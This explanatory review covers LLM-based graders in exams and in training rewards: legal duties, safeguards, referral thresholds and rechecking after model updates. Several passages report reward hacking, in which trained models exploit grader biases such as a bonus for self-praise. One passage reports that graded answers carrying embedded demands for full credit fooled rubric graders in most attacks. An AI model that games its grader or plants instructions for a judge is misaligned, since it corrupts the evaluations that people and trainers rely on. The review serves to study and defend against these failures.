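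A builder should test a monitoring grader on the answers it flags as well as on random ones. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026), a grader checked a system that turns questions into database queries. Its kappa with people was 0.42 on 200 random questions but 0.04 on 234 that it had flagged. Part of this drop is automatic, because the grader's verdicts vary little on a set chosen by its own flags. But GPT-5.4-mini, with the same prompt, reached 0.67 on the random questions and 0.63 on the flagged ones, so a better grader could judge the flagged cases.

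### Examinations

An exam candidate has only one script, so a grader that is right on average can still give that candidate the wrong score. Nagl's review describes the legal requirements for exam grading, mainly in Germany, where the constitutional freedom of occupation applies to exams that control entry to a profession.

German examiners have to read every script themselves and apply their own standards equally to all of them. They can't mark a defensible solution as wrong, but they can give fewer points for a weak argument. They also can't penalise the same error twice. If a candidate wrongly decides that a contract is void, and the rest of the analysis follows correctly from that decision, the examiner can deduct points for the decision but not for later steps that are wrong only because of it. Examiners have to give candidates the essential reasons for their grade, but they don't have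 to give a reason for every point. If a candidate raises a substantiated objection, the same examiners have to reconsider the grade.

High agreement with examiners does not show that a grader meets these requirements. Nagl found no tests of automatic graders of legal answers on alternative solutions or follow-on errors. In the study of Thai bar exam essays, when the grading rules gave no guidance, 22 of 26 model graders scored at or near the majority reading among three examiners. None reproduced the defensible minority reading.

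The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with safeguards, or based on explicit consent. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision of this kind if someone else's decision draws strongly on it. A model's grade may therefore still count as a solely automated decision if an examiner simply signs it off. It is unsettled how thorough the examiner's review has to be. Even where a GDPR exception applies, German law still requires the examiner's personal evaluation.

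The EU AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Their developers have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, and make the systems accurate and resistant to manipulation. Universities that use such a system have to assign competent people with the authority to overrule it, and tell candidates about its use. Candidates can demand an explanation of the part the system played. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027. Nagl thinks a system that only proposes a grade for the examiner to review is unlikely to be exempt.

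Nagl proposes seven safeguards for a grader that assists examiners:

| Safeguard | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Rubric | Points for arguments instead of bare results, with separate paths for alternative solutions |
| Evidence | A quotation for every credit, which a program checks against the script |
| Probes | Altered answers with known outcomes, including one with an embedded instruction to the grader |
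| Repeated runs | A sample graded several times, with different models and rubric versions, to find out where the variation comes from |
| Comparison with people | Independent expert grades, with a new comparison whenever the model changes |
| Referral | Unforeseen solutions, contradictions, failed quotations and grades near the pass mark go to the examiner, however confident the model is |
| Records | The rubric and model versions, the proposed grade and every human change, with its reason |

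The probe with an embedded instruction addresses a weakness in rubric-based graders. In one study that Nagl cites, 56.9% of attacks on these graders succeeded when candidates' answers contained instructions such as a demand for full credit. Nagl also advises examiners to form their own view before they see the model's grade, so that it doesn't sway them. Nobody has yet tested all seven safeguards together, or shown that examiners would notice when a confident proposal is wrong.

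For now, Nagl considers the evidence good enough for using automated graders to give feedback on practice exams, run benchmarks, and assist an examiner. No study has validated using them to grade exams for credit without an examiner. An automated grader could still be useful as a second reader. When researchers reviewed the largest differences between a model's and a professor's grades on American law exams, they found mistakes by both.

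### Grades as training rewards

In training, the grader's score serves as the reward, and reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring answers more likely. If the grader mistakenly rewards something, the model can learn to do it everywhere. Researchers call this reward hacking, or over-optimisation.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated it by planting a known bias in the reward:

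reward = ordinary grade + 0.5b

Here b is 1 if the answer has some irrelevant feature, such as a particular word or self-praise, and 0 otherwise. The small model they trained, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. In a similar run on following instructions, the self-praising model did worse than the normally trained model on a test of that skill. But it did slightly better on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark that also uses a model grader, so a second grader can evidently fail to detect the problem.

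Ordinary graders have biases that nobody planted. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared the graders with a panel of three leading models, which agreed with human experts about as much as the experts agreed with each other. Every 25 training steps, they calculated what share of the criteria the grader had newly marked as met were rejected by all three panel models.

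| Grader and subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credits rejected by the whole panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

An agreement of 83% might be acceptable for a rough comparison of chatbots, but in training it led to a reward that was mostly wrong about new improvements. The first column describes answers from the untrained model. Training moves the model towards the kinds of answers the grader gets wrong, so agreement measured beforehand overstates how well the grader will do. The grader's most common mistake was to give credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them.

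A stronger grader could not fix a gap in the rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. It rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something and less than 9% was for avoiding something, so the model gained little by leaving anything out. No physicians judged these comparisons, and the panel may have its own biases when it works without a rubric, so it is unclear which verdict physicians would agree with.

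In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar split when they trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics. GPT-4o-mini's score for the model kept rising, to 72%, while the score from a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. A grader that was too lenient by a constant amount would not produce this pattern. To keep the model from relying on the same shortcut every time, they left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. With half left out, Claude's average score late in training was 2 points higher in medicine and 7 points higher in science. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 when no criteria were left out, so the remedy only slows the problem.

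Combining graders can also help, but only if the method accounts for their disagreements. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found that simply averaging several graders' scores did no better than using the best single grader. Giving more weight to confident graders and dropping answers on which the graders strongly disagreed did better than any single grader.

### Expert rubrics in training

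Better rubrics are another defence. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with rubrics written by people and, separately, with rubrics written by o3-mini. The human rubrics did better on seven of nine measures, and the differences on the other two were very small. On the science and maths questions, where experts wrote the human rubrics, answers from the model trained with them had a win rate of 51.8%, compared with 46.4% for the model trained with o3-mini's rubrics.

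Even expert rubrics cannot anticipate everything a model will do, so the researchers had o3-mini compare answers from the model in training with answers from an earlier version and turn any important differences into new criteria. For instance, a rubric might reward an answer for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky, but not penalise it for adding irrelevant chemistry. Adding such criteria during training raised the win rate on expert questions to between 56.5% and 61.0%, depending on which earlier version they used. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers, so these win rates do not show that experts preferred them.

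Other work supports the value of expert input. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that synthetic rubrics trained models better when the model writing them was given a reference answer. The gap between synthetic and expert rubrics may be narrowing. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) generate several rubrics, keep the one that best separates good answers from bad, and revise it. Scores from these rubrics matched scores from expert rubrics 9% better than those from the best rival method, and training with them gave a 4.5% better result on HealthBench than the strongest synthetic alternative. Because that training comparison is with another synthetic method, it does not show that synthetic rubrics train models as well as expert ones.

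Asking experts is the direct way to find out whether they think training has improved a model. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), clinicians compared the original and trained versions of a medical model on 97 cases, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's information gathering in 90.7% of ratings. On empathy and tone, they preferred the trained model in 29.9% and the original in 8.2%, with the rest tied. A builder can repeat such a comparison during training and stop when the experts no longer see an improvement, even if the reward is still rising. Collecting 100 expert grades at each of five points would cost about $4,000 at the clinicians' rate.

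### Sending uncertain cases to experts

If a grader's confidence scores show which of its verdicts are doubtful, the builder can accept the confident ones and send the rest to experts. Raising the confidence threshold normally brings closer agreement with experts on the accepted cases, but leaves the experts more cases to grade.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) show in *Trust or Escalate* how to choose the threshold so that agreement on the accepted cases reaches a target. Using a calibration sample, they lower the threshold step by step, each time calculating how high the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be, and stop before it exceeds what the target allows. Suppose the target is 90% agreement and the builder wants to be 90% sure of reaching it. If the grader is confident on 100 answers in the sample and disagrees with people on five, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%,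 so the threshold is acceptable. With six disagreements, it could be just over 10%, so the threshold is too low, even though observed agreement is 94%.

Jung and colleagues tested this on pairs of summaries, with 500 pairs in the calibration sample and 1,000 random splits of the data.

| How to choose the threshold | Cases the models decided | Splits that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 0% |
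| Accept if GPT-4 is at least 90% confident | 90% | 42% |
| Aim for 90% agreement in the sample, ignoring chance | 58% | 48% |
| Allow for chance, as above | 56% | 91% |

Allowing for chance barely reduced coverage and made the target nearly twice as likely to be met. The last row also used two cheaper models, which decided more than half of the accepted cases. With a target of 80% on chatbot comparisons, the models could decide 79% of cases. For 10,000 answers, 56% coverage would leave 4,400 for the experts, costing about $35,000, and 79% coverage would leave 2,100, costing about $17,000. These models are old, and newer ones should decide more cases at the same level of agreement. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) raises coverage by giving uncertain cases a second automatic evaluation before the grader abstains.

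The method depends on how well the grader's confidence reflects its chance of being right. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), JEV, a cheap model that returns probabilities instead of text, sent the comparisons it was uncertain about to GPT-6. On one set it sent 31% of them, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of the cost. On two harder sets it had to send 74%. JEV's confidence was less reliable when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. On open-ended prose without a reference answer, the kind of work for which builders most need experts, every language model tested was confident but did little better than chance.

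Passing doubtful cases to another model is also a weak substitute for passing them to people. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the median verdict of three language models repeated 73 of 84 mistakes that one classifier had made with high confidence. A builder should also send experts a random sample of the confident verdicts, since a rule that selects only doubtful cases will miss these mistakes.

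Sometimes the type of verdict, pass or fail, is a better guide to a grader's reliability than its confidence. In *ECG-LLM* (2025), an expert checked a grader's verdicts on answers about electrocardiography (recording the heart's electrical activity) and agreed with 80% of them. The expert confirmed every answer the grader had passed, but also accepted nearly half of those it had failed. If this held on a larger sample, the builder could accept the passes and send only the fails to an expert.

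None of this guarantees a correct verdict for a particular person. An agreement rate of 90% on accepted cases still means up to one in ten is wrong, and no expert reviews those cases. In one calculus exam that Nagl cites, people had to grade about 70% of items for the results to reach human accuracy. Where a single mistake could do serious harm, as in a licensing exam, it is safer for an expert to review every case.

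### Rechecking the grader

A grader that passed its tests may behave differently after the model behind it is updated. At MagicSchool, one such update cut a grader's pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products had not become worse. Nagl cites a study in which model updates changed graders' severity by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. A builder should therefore keep the grader on one model version where the supplier allows it, and test any new version before switching.

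If the task and the standard haven't changed, the expert grades from the original test are still valid, and the builder only has to run the new version of the grader on the same answers. For a more precise comparison, both versions can grade 1,000 fresh answers, and experts can grade only those on which the versions disagree. Suppose the versions disagree about whether 60 answers pass, and the experts side with the new version on 40 and the old one on 20. The new version's accuracy is then two percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points, and the expert time costs less than $500. This shows which version is better but not how accurate either is, because both could be wrong on the 940 answers where they agree.

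A change of task or chatbot requires new expert grades and a new calibration sample. For instance, a referral threshold chosen for questions about medicines may be too low for questions about mental health. Users may start asking different questions without anyone noticing at first, so it makes sense to have experts grade a small random sample at regular intervals.

A new professional standard is the easiest change to miss, because the grader can still match the old expert grades perfectly. Suppose new guidance tells pharmacists to recommend an extra blood test to patients who take warfarin with paracetamol. The grader would continue to pass answers that leave it out, and comparing its grades with last year's expert grades would show no problem. Someone has to be responsible for tracking changes in the guidance, updating the rubric and having experts regrade the affected criteria. Until that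 is done, a high agreement rate only shows that the grader applies the old standard well.
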